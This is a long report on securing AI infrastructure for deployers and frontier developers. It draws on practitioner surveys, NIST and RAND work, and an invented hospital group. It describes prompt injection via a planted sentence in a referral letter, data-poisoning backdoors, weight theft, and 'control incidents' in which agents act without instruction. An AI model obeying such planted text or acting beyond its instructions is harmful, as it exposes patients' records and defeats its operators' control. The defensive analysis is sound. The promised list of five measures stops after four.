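# Securing AI infrastructure: what practitioners want required and how a rule could require it

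## What AI infrastructure consists of and how it is attacked

AI infrastructure is the chips, data centres, networks, software, data, model files and accounts that an organisation needs to train and run an AI system. Much of it is the same equipment that runs a bank's website or a university's email, with the same weaknesses, but some of it has no close counterpart in older computing. Surveys of IT professionals, including one by the software company SolarWinds, have found that they want governments to regulate AI and that security is their top priority. A government that wants to act on this has to decide what a rule would protect, and from whom.

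An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training on data. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight", while others keep the weights on their own machines and sell access over the internet. An organisation runs a model by loading its weights into an inference server, software that takes in requests and returns the model's output. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a database or an email account, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. A deployer is any organisation that runs or uses an AI system, whether or not it built the model. In security work, a control is a specific protective measure, such as requiring a login or keeping a log, and a baseline is the minimum set of controls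 for a class of systems.

People use "AI security" for several different activities. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separated three of them in the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that others carry out with AI. Requirements for AI infrastructure belong to the first. This category is still broad, because the draft's definition of an AI system, as National Law Review reports it, includes the infrastructure and even the organisations that incorporate AI. Making a model behave safely, so that it does not deceive its users or help with dangerous projects, is a separate task, but it depends partly on securing the weights, because a thief who has them can retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests.

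### Two organisations

A hospital group might download an open-weight model and run it on four rented servers. The servers contain GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Staff use the model through an agent connected to patient records. The group is a deployer. It has not trained any model, and it does not own the servers.

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold above which US state law treats it as a frontier developer. One chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,000 years to do that many, so the company uses many chips at once. It sells access to its older models and keeps its newest weights unreleased.

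The two organisations, both invented, need to protect different things. The hospital group has no reason to keep its weights secret, because anyone can download the same file. It does need to verify that its copy matches the one the developer published, keep the service running, and prevent anyone from reaching the records through the agent. For the developer, keeping one set of files secret is among its highest priorities.

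### The layers

The table runs from the building upwards.

| Layer | What an attacker gains | Does ordinary IT have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Interruption; physical access to machines | Yes |
| Chips and firmware | Scarce hardware; hidden, lasting control of a machine | Yes, but GPUs add components of their own |
| Network | Eavesdropping; a route from a weak machine to a valuable one | Yes |
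| Cloud accounts | Stolen computing time; control of whatever the account manages | Yes |
| Training data and code | Tampering that surfaces later in the model; theft of data and research ideas | Code yes, training data no |
| Model weights | The whole model; a chance to substitute an altered one | No |
| Inference server | Users' questions and answers; free use of the model; interruption | Mostly: it is a web service running newer software |
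| Agents' tools and credentials | A route into records, email and other systems | Credentials yes, but not a holder that stray text can redirect |

Data centres have come under physical attack. On 1 March 2026 drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware, in *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, reported that the strikes took offline two of the three availability zones in Amazon's UAE region, which are groups of data centres kept apart so that one can fail without the others. A customer that had spread its systems across those two zones for safety would have lost both. Amazon expected a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

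An attacker can also stop the computing by disabling a building's cooling, because GPUs run hot and have to be shut down if they cannot be cooled. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Data Center Security* (2026), lists cooling systems and building-management software among the likely targets. It cites as a precedent an October 2026 attack in which attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets, and the affected stores had to throw out stock.

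Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and controls it beneath the operating system. Tampering with firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of everything above it, which matters to anyone who rents servers. The hospital group has to trust that the previous tenant of its four servers did not tamper with their firmware, and it has little means of checking.

GPU time is expensive, so thieves steal passwords to cloud accounts that can rent GPUs, even when they have no interest in the victim's work. They can mine cryptocurrency or resell the capacity while the victim pays the bill. Inference servers that don't require a login are valuable to thieves for much the same reason, and internet scans keep finding them.

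At the code layer, AI systems, like other software, depend on programs written by other people. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (document AI 100-2 E2025), notes that they also depend on collected data, third-party models and plugins. This layer also includes a developer's research ideas, which an engineer can take out of the building just by remembering them. RAND, a US policy research organisation, found in a study of these "algorithmic insights" that they are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation.

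### What is new about AI systems

The weights of a leading AI model would fit on a few disks. RAND's earlier report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), put their size in the terabytes and cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those figures are old, but the weights are still the product of all the computing, data and research that went into training. To run the model, a thief who has the weights needs only its architecture, which is hard to keep secret and which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). By 2024, RAND had already identified one definite leak of a model that was among the best available at the time, and a second case that might count as one.

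The size of the weights file helps the defender, since terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a short document. Commercial use makes defense harder, because paying customers expect answers at all hours and the developer cannot just disconnect the machines that hold the weights. Someone who can only send questions to the model gets something less valuable than the file. Vassilev and colleagues describe work that recovered one layer of commercial language models through queries, and earlier theoretical work that found exact copying by this route impossible. An imitation trained on the model's answers is still a real concern, and RAND lists it as a threat.

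Developers of large models collect text from all over the public web, where anybody can plant or alter a page. In a data poisoning attack, someone does so to change what the model learns. The result may be a backdoor, which lets the model behave normally until a particular word or phrase appears and then makes it do what the attacker wanted. Vassilev and colleagues report that poisoning a relatively small share of the data can be enough, and that finding the poisoned part of a large collection may be very difficult. They also cite experiments in which backdoors survived both further training by a later user and additional safety training. This is the hospital group's problem as much as the developer's. A scanner can find malicious code packed into a downloaded model file, but not a backdoor spread across the model's billions of numerical parameters, and methods for detecting such backdoors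 are still experimental.

The third novelty is that a language model receives instructions and data together as one run of text, whereas a conventional program keeps them apart, or should. Nothing in the model's design reliably marks which words carry authority. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes commands that someone typed into a form. They call the attack indirect prompt injection when the instruction is planted in a document or web page that the model retrieves. Suppose an outside clinic sends the hospital group a referral letter containing a sentence addressed to the agent. When a doctor makes an ordinary request for a summary, the agent also follows that sentence, using its own legitimate access to the records, so the attacker never has to log in.

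Language models so far lack the kind of well-understood remedy for injection that databases have. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that current defences do not give full protection, and that designers may do better to assume some injections will succeed and limit the damage. They attribute this to a lack of theory. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions, whereas machine-learning defences are used because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, extending the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuous monitoring and updating as the security model for AI. Deployers could not comply with a law that required them to use an injection-proof model, because nobody can sell them one.

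### How NIST classifies the attacks

The 2025 taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, access, and knowledge. The two stages are training, which includes poisoning attacks, and deployment, which includes injection attacks.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four goals for attacks on generative systems, which produce text, images or other content. An availability attack keeps legitimate users from getting timely answers. An integrity attack makes the system work against its purpose, as when planted text causes a summary to leave out a patient's allergy. A privacy attack extracts information, including personal data and details of the model's weights, though a security engineer would class the weights as a matter of confidentiality. Misuse means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's output. The user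 is often the attacker in cases of misuse and often the victim in indirect injection.

Attackers who know a system completely can mount stronger attacks than those who see only its answers. The hospital group's model is open-weight, so anyone can study it on a private machine. Keeping weights secret gives only partial protection, because some attacks developed on open models also work against closed ones.

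The taxonomy has no category for break-ins through unpatched software or the theft of computing time, because Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave attacks on the underlying platform to ordinary cybersecurity. This omits a lot, since RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups, and only five are specific to AI. The other 33 include cracked passwords, misconfigured systems, wiretaps, bribed employees and armed break-ins. But RAND's report covers only theft, so it leaves out poisoning and most injection. A rule-writer who relied on either document alone would miss much of what threatens the hospital group.

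The taxonomy's coverage of agents has aged fastest. The 2025 edition gives them a short section and describes research on their security as at an early stage. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November that focuses on agents. The draft is open for comment until 18 December, so the 2025 edition remains the latest final version.

### Who attacks

A threat model is a statement of what an organisation is protecting, which attackers it is guarding against, and what resources those attackers have. RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, ranks attackers in five categories of "operational capacity", each with all the abilities of the ones below it. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says the categories range from opportunistic criminals seeking money to highly resourced nation-state operations. The middle category includes skilled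 hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees. Nearly all the experts were worried about attacks by insiders.

Attackers at the top of this scale differ from the rest partly in the methods they can use. Eight of the 38 routes to the weights were probably out of reach for the lower three categories but feasible for one or both of the upper two. Past spending also matters. A state service that already owns the tools for an attack can reuse them for very little, so the attack might cost it much less than an outsider would estimate from the cost of developing them. RAND cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on its own cyber operations.

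These rankings deserve some caution. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary criminals but much less about states. Most state operations never become public, so RAND thinks its assessments may be too low. The scores also date from 2024, and WilmerHale warns that AI tools can now make less sophisticated attackers more capable.

The developer has to plan for the whole scale of attackers, which corresponds to RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5. The hospital group's likely attackers are lower on that scale: someone scanning for open servers, a gang that wants patient records or a ransom, an employee with a grudge, or the sender of a doctored letter. The hospital group controls its accounts, its inference server and what the agent may access. The company it rents from owns the building, the chips and the firmware, so a rule that bound only the hospital group would not cover them.

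## What IT and security practitioners want governments to require

Most of the evidence about what IT and security practitioners want governments to require comes from surveys that technology companies paid for. These surveys ask about regulation in very general terms.

### The SolarWinds survey

SolarWinds' *IT Trends Report 2024* (2024) covers a survey of nearly 700 IT staff and managers. SolarWinds, which sells software for monitoring and managing computer systems, hired the research firm UserEvidence to run the survey. Most respondents (88%) supported more government oversight of AI. Their priorities for regulation were security (72%), privacy (64%), misinformation (55%) and transparency (50%).

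In its report, SolarWinds wrote only "security" and did not indicate what governments should do about it. Its press release of 17 September 2024, *Majority of IT professionals welcome greater AI regulation*, described the same 72% as "emphasising the need for measures to secure infrastructure". Two months later, Sharma (2024), in *EMEA IT pros demand AI rules to tame finance, security, and trust*, covered the results for Europe, the Middle East and Africa with the phrase "the need for government measures to address security". SolarWinds did not print the question in its report, so outsiders can't tell which wording is closest to what respondents read. The word "infrastructure" may have come from whoever wrote the press release, so it is weak evidence of what respondents wanted.

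The respondents were not a random sample of IT professionals. Of the 700, 54% worked in the technology industry and only 5%, or about 35 people, worked in healthcare. Two-thirds of the organisations had invested more than $5 million in AI. The 95% margin of error for the 72% result is 1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 700), or about 3.3 percentage points, but that formula assumes a random sample and doesn't account for who was surveyed. The regional figures suggest how much the result can vary with the sample. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 67% of the 297 respondents chose security, which implies about 76% among everyone else.

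It is also unclear whether the 72% is a share of all respondents or only of the 88% who supported more oversight. SolarWinds introduces the figure as "their top priorities" right after describing those supporters. If it covers only them, the share of all respondents is 0.88 × 0.72, or about 63%, which is still a majority for security. SolarWinds attributes the figure for misinformation to "respondents", which suggests the whole sample, but it seems to have confused a subgroup with the whole sample elsewhere. It reports in its summary that 47% of all respondents have had negative experiences with AI, but in its detailed results the figure is 41%, and 48% of those people blame privacy problems.

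### Other surveys of practitioners

Several other surveys had similar findings. Trellix's *The Mind of the CISO* covers chief information security officers (CISOs). StrongDM's *The State of AI in Cybersecurity Report* and ISC2's *AI Survey* (2024) cover a wider range of security workers. Infosecurity Magazine, in *CIISec*, reported early findings from the annual survey of the Chartered Institute of Information Security (CIISec), a British professional body.

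| Survey | Who answered, and when | Main result on regulation | Sponsor's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Nearly 700 IT staff and managers; 2024 | 88% support more government oversight of AI | IT monitoring and management software |
| Trellix | 500 CISOs in the US and Canada; March and April 2024 | 99.8% want more regulation; 55% name data privacy and protection | Threat-detection software |
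| StrongDM | 600 US cybersecurity workers, online; October 2024 | 76% say AI should be "heavily regulated" | Software that controls access to infrastructure |
| ISC2 | Cybersecurity professionals; published February 2024 | 82% see a need for comprehensive and specific rules on AI's safe and ethical use | Professional certifications |
| CIISec, in Infosecurity Magazine | CIISec members and others in the profession; while the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was before Parliament | 69% say current cybersecurity laws are not strict enough | Represents the profession |

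CIISec asked about cybersecurity law in general, so its 69% figure is not specific to AI. The survey is more informative about enforcement. It found that 56% of respondents wanted senior managers to face sanctions, prosecution or fines after serious incidents, and that 91% held the board responsible for breaches, while 31% named the CISO.

Of the 500 CISOs Trellix surveyed, 499 agreed that AI needs more regulation in some area, but that statement is so broad that agreeing with it shows little support for any particular rule. Only 55% chose data privacy and protection, the area Trellix highlights.

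It is also unclear whether practitioners who worry about "security" are thinking of AI systems as the target. Most of the threats in these surveys are attacks that others carry out with AI, which the first section separated from the problem of securing AI itself. StrongDM's respondents most often named AI-driven malware (33%) and data breaches (30%) as their biggest concern. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Pros Embrace AI, Over 80% Believe It Will Enhance Jobs*, ISC2's respondents ranked deepfakes (76%) and disinformation campaigns (70%) above data poisoning (52%), theft of intellectual property (41%) and unauthorised access (35%). Somebody with these worries might choose "security" in a survey and mean that the government should do more about criminals who use AI, which would call for a different law from one on the hospital group's servers.

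The companies' interests probably affect their advice more than their numbers. UserEvidence says it does not let clients change results, and Trellix used an outside research agency, Vanson Bourne. But Trellix recommends funding for several kinds of security product, including one it sells, and SolarWinds directs readers to its own AI principles. Security workers also have an interest, since stricter law tends to bring them larger budgets and more authority. Some may also not know which measures are right, since 41% of ISC2's respondents said they had little or no expertise in securing AI.

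More recent polls by professional bodies mostly cover other subjects. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, surveyed more than 3,400 people for its 2026 AI Pulse Poll. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) lists the poll's subjects as AI use, policies and standards, workforce effects, incident readiness and security. In July, ISC2 (2026) published a survey of 856 professionals about how AI is changing their jobs. Of those surveyed, 63% said they were spending more time checking AI output. Neither organisation presented its poll as a test of what the law should require.

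The UK government came closer when it consulted on a code of practice of named measures. techUK's *Government responds to call for views on the cyber security* lists the code's principles, which include securing infrastructure and the supply chain, testing, regular updates and monitoring. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, the minister reported 123 responses and described them as "overwhelmingly supportive". These were reactions to the government's own plan from people and organisations who had chosen to reply. The code is also voluntary, so respondents could support it without wanting any of it to become law.

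### Interviews with 15 people in industry

*Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) draws on one-hour interviews with 15 people in Ireland and the UK, whom the researchers found through their professional networks. Six worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity and three in data analytics. The others worked in areas such as product design, customer support and marketing. Security was only one topic in the interviews, which covered trustworthy AI in general, including bias and environmental effects.

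Eleven of the 15 complained that there were no AI-specific standards for trustworthiness, and 13 said companies were rushing to adopt AI without properly considering the risks. Ten felt they had to take their suppliers' compliance on faith. Some said even a site visit could not fully establish whether a supplier's governance was sound. The hospital group is in this position with the company it rents servers from.

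Interviewees' most specific complaint was about audits, particularly those for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. They described auditors who discussed findings with the company before writing the official report, which gave the company a chance to influence it. The company pays the auditor, and its staff may receive bonuses for getting the certificate. Audits also tended to focus more on whether documents existed than on whether they were any good.

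Only a few interviewees made each of these points. Two described financial pressure on auditors to approve, three said that ISO standards were no longer sufficient and that AI systems needed real-time technical assessment, and two wanted certificates that somebody could validate with numbers. One person made two of these complaints, so they came from six people, five of whom worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity. Nearly all the interviewees in security jobs therefore objected to some aspect of how certification works. The study interviewed fifteen people from the researchers' own contacts, so it cannot show how common this view is, but it does give reasons for the view, which the larger surveys do not.

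Seven interviewees thought fines and orders to stop an activity did at least some good, but five thought fines were too low or not effective enough. They said companies often treat a fine as an acceptable cost. Some preferred banning a company from the activity in which it broke the rules, because that would hurt its profits more.

### What specialists in AI security put first

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed ranking of measures. People at Irregular and RAND led the work, with co-authors from several other organisations. The researchers invited 30 senior experts to scoping interviews, and five took part. The researchers used these interviews to list about 60 possible projects, which they took to a workshop with 14 participants: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants added ideas,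 the researchers merged duplicates, and the participants then scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated how much work each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts in each area.

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage by other states | Shared hub of AI security resources |
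| 2 | Information and incident sharing | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (simulated attacks) |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | Incident response frameworks and playbooks |
| 4 | Confidential computing, which protects data and weights while in use | Risk management framework for agents |
| 5 | Research on using AI to write more secure code | Threat models of an AI system attacking its own host |
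| 6 | Public-private partnerships on security | Information and incident sharing |
| 7 | Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems | AI security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware module for weights | Analysis of how AI capabilities could affect society |
| 9 | Formal verification, or mathematical proof, of security properties | Standard taxonomy of terms |
| 10 | Risk management framework for agents | Government background checks for sensitive staff |

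The exact order in the left-hand column means little. Before averaging, Gekker and colleagues converted the scores of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions participants had seen, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. With at most 14 people scoring, one person who moved from 4 to 5 would raise a project's average by at least 6.4 points. The deterrence strategy in first place averaged 46.89 and formal verification in ninth averaged 35.20, a gap of 11.7 points that two people could have closed by giving formal verification a 5 instead of a 4.

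For cost-effectiveness, the researchers divided average importance by average effort multiplied by one more than the number of existing efforts:

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

This formula favours cheap work that few others are doing. The resource hub ranked first even though its importance score was only 8.75, less than the value of a single rating of 4. Its overall score of 2.29 implies a denominator of about 4, whereas the deterrence strategy's 0.18 implies one of about 260. A high rank in this column therefore doesn't mean that experts consider a measure essential.

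Some of the authors disclose that they stand to gain from the recommendations. Irregular sells red-teaming and auditing to AI developers and governments, and its researchers helped to design the study. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring agents. RAND told its peer reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for any sign that the method favoured the companies. Auditing protocols had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score, 1.74, but the published list in that category oddly leaves them out, which runs against Irregular's interest.

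None of the 18 distinct items in the table is a legal duty on a company. Most are research, government programmes or shared tools. Several could supply what a future law would need, since a government can hardly require an audit before somebody has worked out what auditors should check. Gekker and colleagues do say, when discussing public-private partnerships, that governments could "incentivize and where necessary, mandate" costly protections. They argue that each extra layer of security costs a developer more, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society, and that common legal requirements would put competing developers on an equal footing. This is a good argument for a mandate, but it applies mainly to the developer in the first section. It is weaker for the hospital group, which would itself suffer much of the damage from poor security.

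### Practitioners who fear over-regulation

In StrongDM's survey, 15% disagreed that AI should be heavily regulated, and StrongDM reports a concern that too much regulation would hold back innovation. Opposition was stronger among companies. The trade association techUK (2024) consulted its members on the UK code. Some agreed with the government's plan, but most of those who contributed saw no need for a new national code on AI security. The difference may be partly because companies would have to pay for compliance, while the surveys mostly reached individual employees, who would not.

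Practitioners also worry about rules that keep changing. Among the CISOs Trellix surveyed, 97% were concerned about shifting regulation of AI, but 92% said using generative AI without clear regulation would put their organisation at risk. A CISO can want clear regulation and also want it to stay the same for a few years.

A badly written rule may produce little besides paperwork. Five of the 15 interviewees were confused about what the EU's AI Act would mean in practice. Some described departments that saw compliance documents as a distraction and wanted another department to handle them. Gekker and colleagues want standards that specify measurable controls, such as encryption and network segmentation, rather than vague instructions to protect weights "adequately". They also warn that rigid checklists become obsolete as threats change, and that excessive staff vetting can slow research and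 deter talented people.

Supporters of regulation do not necessarily want AI to slow down, either. In the SolarWinds survey, 46% wished their organisation would adopt AI faster and 56% wanted it to invest more. A security rule that delayed every new system by months would probably lose some support. These objections seem to be more about how a government writes rules, and how many it writes, than about whether an inference server should require a login.

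### Measures that practitioners can be said to want

No survey described here gave practitioners a list of measures and asked which should be compulsory, so any list of what they want required involves some inference. The list below separates what practitioners said from what a rule-writer would have to add. It includes measures that practitioners asked governments to act on, called for without mentioning the law, or supported in a voluntary form.

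| Measure | Evidence | Stated or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Government rules on AI security and data privacy | SolarWinds: 72% and 64%; Trellix: 55% for privacy | Stated, but without naming any measure |
| Penalties for senior managers after serious incidents | CIISec, in Infosecurity Magazine: 56% | Stated for cybersecurity in general; inferred for AI |
| Security standards written for AI | McCormack and colleagues: 11 of 15, on trustworthiness; Gekker and colleagues | Need stated; legal duty inferred |
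| Audits that test systems as well as documents | McCormack and colleagues: a few interviewees; Gekker and colleagues | Need stated; legal duty inferred |
| Reporting and sharing of incidents | Gekker and colleagues | Need stated; legal duty inferred |
| Limits on what agents can reach and do | Gekker and colleagues | Need stated; legal duty inferred |
| Stronger protection of secret weights, and vetting of staff with access | Gekker and colleagues | Need stated for the most capable models; legal duty inferred |
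| Secure infrastructure, supply-chain checks, updates, testing and monitoring | Responses to the UK code, as described by the UK Parliament | Support stated for a voluntary code; legal duty inferred |
| Required logins, restricted accounts and logs | None of the surveys asked | Inferred from the general demand for security |

The last row contains the most ordinary measures but has the weakest direct evidence. It is still fairly safe to infer that practitioners want these measures required. Someone who wants the government to require security would hardly accept an inference server that anyone on the internet can use, and specialists may leave such measures off a list of priorities because they take them for granted. The inference about weights is less certain. Gekker and colleagues present the tamper-proof module as something engineers have yet to design and build, so the experts who ranked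 it highly were asking for its development, and a law could not yet require companies to install it.

All the requirements in these rows would apply to the developer. Most would also apply to the hospital group, but not the one on secret weights.

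## Security measures for organisations that run AI systems

A deployer can get most of the protection it needs from established security measures. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, told an online audience that the controls for AI would "largely be similar to those required for any type of software". For model poisoning, for example, they listed 11 controls from NIST's general catalogue that could help, including input checks, system monitoring and protection of stored data. The harder part is remembering to apply such controls to AI. An IT department with strict rules for staff passwords may, for example, still give an AI agent a key that never expires.

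### Listing the systems and closing them off

An organisation should start by listing every model, server and agent, with the accounts each one uses and a named person responsible for it. Nobody can patch a server or shut down an agent that they don't know about. *Who's Minding the Agent?*, a plan from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, also begins with finding all the agents, registering each one as an identity, and getting rid of shared accounts. NIST (2026), a draft outline issued in January, would extend an organisation's record of approved settings to cover machine-learning libraries, data pipelines and model configuration. The list needs continual updating, and it will miss any AI service that a department signs up for without telling IT.

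The organisation should then take its AI servers off the public internet where it can, and require a login on the rest. Some widely used inference servers accept requests from anyone who can reach them unless the operator turns on logins.

A login keeps out strangers who find the server by scanning the internet. It is much less effective against someone with a stolen password, so staff should also have to use a second factor, such as a security key. A login doesn't stop legitimate users from abusing their access. Adding one costs little if the organisation already has a single sign-on system, because the AI server can use the same one.

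Separating the AI servers from other networks limits where an intruder can go next. The hospital group could set its inference servers to accept requests only from the agent's software and to refuse connections to payroll or staff email. It should also block most outward connections, because a thief has to get the data out. These restrictions slow the technical staff down. AI software often downloads libraries and model files from the internet, so blocking outward traffic tends to break things at first, and every new tool for the agent needs a new network rule. Separation also doesn't prevent misuse of the connections it allows. The agent is permitted to reach the patient records, so anyone who can steer the agent can reach them too. The Coalition for Secure AI warns about this case, in which an agent passes a check at the edge of the network and then works unchecked inside it.

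### Keys, models and updates

Programs prove their identity to one another with keys, long strings that work like passwords. An organisation should keep its keys in a dedicated store that releases them only to approved programs. Each program should have its own key, so that staff can cancel a leaked one without stopping everything else. In its January outline, NIST suggests separate identities for training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents, with each service account restricted to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. Replacing an old shared key is tedious because somebody has to find every program that uses it, and missing one may interrupt a service.

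A key store doesn't help when an attacker tricks the program that is allowed to use the key. Some basic security practices for agents are also unsettled. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asks what would count as strong authentication for an agent, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke its keys.

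The hospital group should check where its model came from before loading it, usually by comparing hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the string, so a copy whose hash matches the developer's is the file the developer published. Some model file formats can also carry program code that runs on loading, so the group should prefer formats that hold only numbers. These checks take minutes and stop an attacker from swapping in an altered file, but they don't detect a backdoor that was in the original. According to the *SAFE-AI Full Report* from MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, most organisations will get their models from outside, with little or no way to determine the risks of running them.

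If the agent searches a collection of clinical guidelines, the group should also record who added each document, because a planted page can carry an injection. Some specialists want organisations to put all of this into an AI bill of materials, an inventory of what went into a system. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) lists 14 possible fields, including the model's version and provider, its cryptographic signature, a hash of the weights now running, the origin of any data used for further training, and the documents the model searches. Some people who commented on NIST's plans thought auditors needed such a list, while others thought the standards and tools were too immature. NIST prefers to publish a minimum set of fields. A hospital group could fill in some of the fields today, but it would depend on the developer for details of the training data, and the developer may not provide them.

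Patching fixes known flaws in the software around the model. NIST proposes scanning for flaws when a system goes into use, after any significant change to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals the organisation chooses according to risk. Patching doesn't fix flaws nobody has reported, and the hospital group can't update the firmware on servers it rents.

AI adds a further delay to updates because staff should test the model's answers as well as check that the server starts. NIST warns that a minor configuration change could significantly alter how a predictive model behaves, and the same caution seems sensible for a language model. With four servers, the group could update one, compare its answers with those of the other three on a fixed set of questions, and then update the rest. If attackers were already exploiting the flaw, the group might have to skip most of these steps.

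### Agents, logs and incidents

Restricting what an agent can reach matters most when the other measures have failed. Suppose an attacker uses the sentence hidden in the outside clinic's referral letter to tell the agent to email 500 patients' records to a stranger. If the agent's account can open only the record of the patient the doctor asked about, and the agent has no tool for sending email, the attacker gets none of the records. The attacker could still make the agent write a misleading summary, because that requires no extra access.

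Under the principle security engineers call least privilege, each account gets only the access it needs. NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST's AI security initiative shows where agent governance breaks*, a commentary on NIST's work, argues that this principle fits agents badly because it was meant for users whose purpose an administrator knows when creating the account, whereas an agent chooses its tools as it works. One answer is to grant permissions for a single task and withdraw them afterwards. Another question in NIST's concept paper is whether permissions can change as an agent's circumstances change. Every restriction makes the agent less useful. An organisation could require a doctor to approve each risky action, but a doctor who sees fifty such requests a day will probably stop reading them.

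Logs help staff notice an attack and work out what happened. An ordinary log shows who logged in and when. An agent's log should also include the request, the documents the model read, each tool it used and the model's version. Without those details, nobody could tell whether the doctor or the letter caused an action. NIST wants automated tools to monitor all activity around a deployed model and alert staff when it falls outside set limits. This may work better for a model that predicts machine failures than for an agent whose tasks change from hour to hour. Detailed logs take up storage, and somebody has to read them. They also contain patient information, so the group has to protect them as carefully as the records.

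The last measure is to prepare for incidents by deciding in advance who may shut the agent down, how staff will work without it and whom to tell. General guidance on this exists, but guidance specific to AI is incomplete. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists work still to do, including updating NIST's incident response guidelines and dividing responsibility more clearly among developers, deployers and users. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

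In October, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) followed with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices under five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but note that the practices may also apply to deployers. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. The referral letter falls outside that definition because an attacker gave the instruction, so the hospital group would need a plan for both kinds of event. One of the practices, checking and strengthening the agent's containment before switching it back on, would be useful in either case. After an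 injection, the letter may still be in the patient's file, where the agent could read it again.

The table shows what an inspector could ask for, and how much of each measure is new with AI.

| Measure | Evidence that it is in place | What is new with AI |
|---|---|---|
| List models, servers and agents | The list, compared with a network scan and the cloud company's bills | Agents and models as entries |
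| Close public access, require logins | A failed attempt to connect from outside without an account | Nothing |
| Separate AI servers | Firewall rules; a failed attempt to connect from an office computer | Nothing |
| Protect keys and passwords | The owner, purpose and last change of each key; staff cancel one on request | Agents that hold keys |
| Check models and data | Matching hashes for the weights now running; a record of who supplied the data | Backdoors that pass the check |
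| Patch | Installed versions compared with published flaws; test answers from before and after | Retesting the model's answers |
| Limit agents | A list of tools and permissions; the result of a test letter with a harmless hidden instruction | Most of it |
| Keep logs | Staff reconstruct a past request that the inspector picks | Records of prompts and tool use |
| Prepare for incidents | The date and result of the last exercise, including a shutdown of the agent | Incidents that the agent itself causes |

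Most of this evidence comes from tests. The Irish and British interviewees who complained about certification said auditors focused too much on whether documents existed, and a firewall policy can exist without anyone applying it.

### Where no reliable measure exists

No measure on the list reliably stops a language model from obeying instructions hidden in text. In the January outline, NIST suggests that software should check incoming data for system commands, much as it would check for SQL injection. That could work for the predictive systems the outline covers, which take inputs like sensor readings. But a language model reads ordinary sentences, and no filter can tell from the words alone whether "Please also check her sister's record" is a doctor's request or an attack, because that depends on who wrote it. A filter that catches common attack phrases is still worth having, as long as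 nobody relies on it.

NIST says the finished guidance may also include a control that restricts inputs to trusted sources. This would suit a factory that feeds a model with data from its own sensors. The hospital group could use it for clinical guidelines but would struggle to use it for referral letters, because they come from other organisations and even a trusted clinic may have been hacked.

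Backdoors in weights are a similar problem, since checking the hash doesn't find them. A rule can still require measures that limit the damage from either kind of attack, such as narrow permissions and a tested way to shut the agent down. It can also require the organisation to record the remaining risk and who accepted it. MITRE discusses this "residual risk" alongside the controls it recommends.

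### The hospital group's first five measures

The hospital group can't do everything at once. Given the attackers it is likely to face, a sensible order would be:

1. List the four servers, the model, the agent and every account they use. It has only one system, so this may take a day, and the other steps depend on it.
2. Close public access to the inference servers and require logins. This removes the easiest target for someone scanning the internet, and it costs little.
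3. Cut the agent's permissions to the record that the doctor is already entitled to see, and remove any tool that can send data outside. This is the best available protection against the doctored letter. It also stops an employee from using the agent to read records that they couldn't open themselves.
4. Give each program its own key, and move the keys out of code and start-up settings. A gang that breaks into one server then gets less from it.
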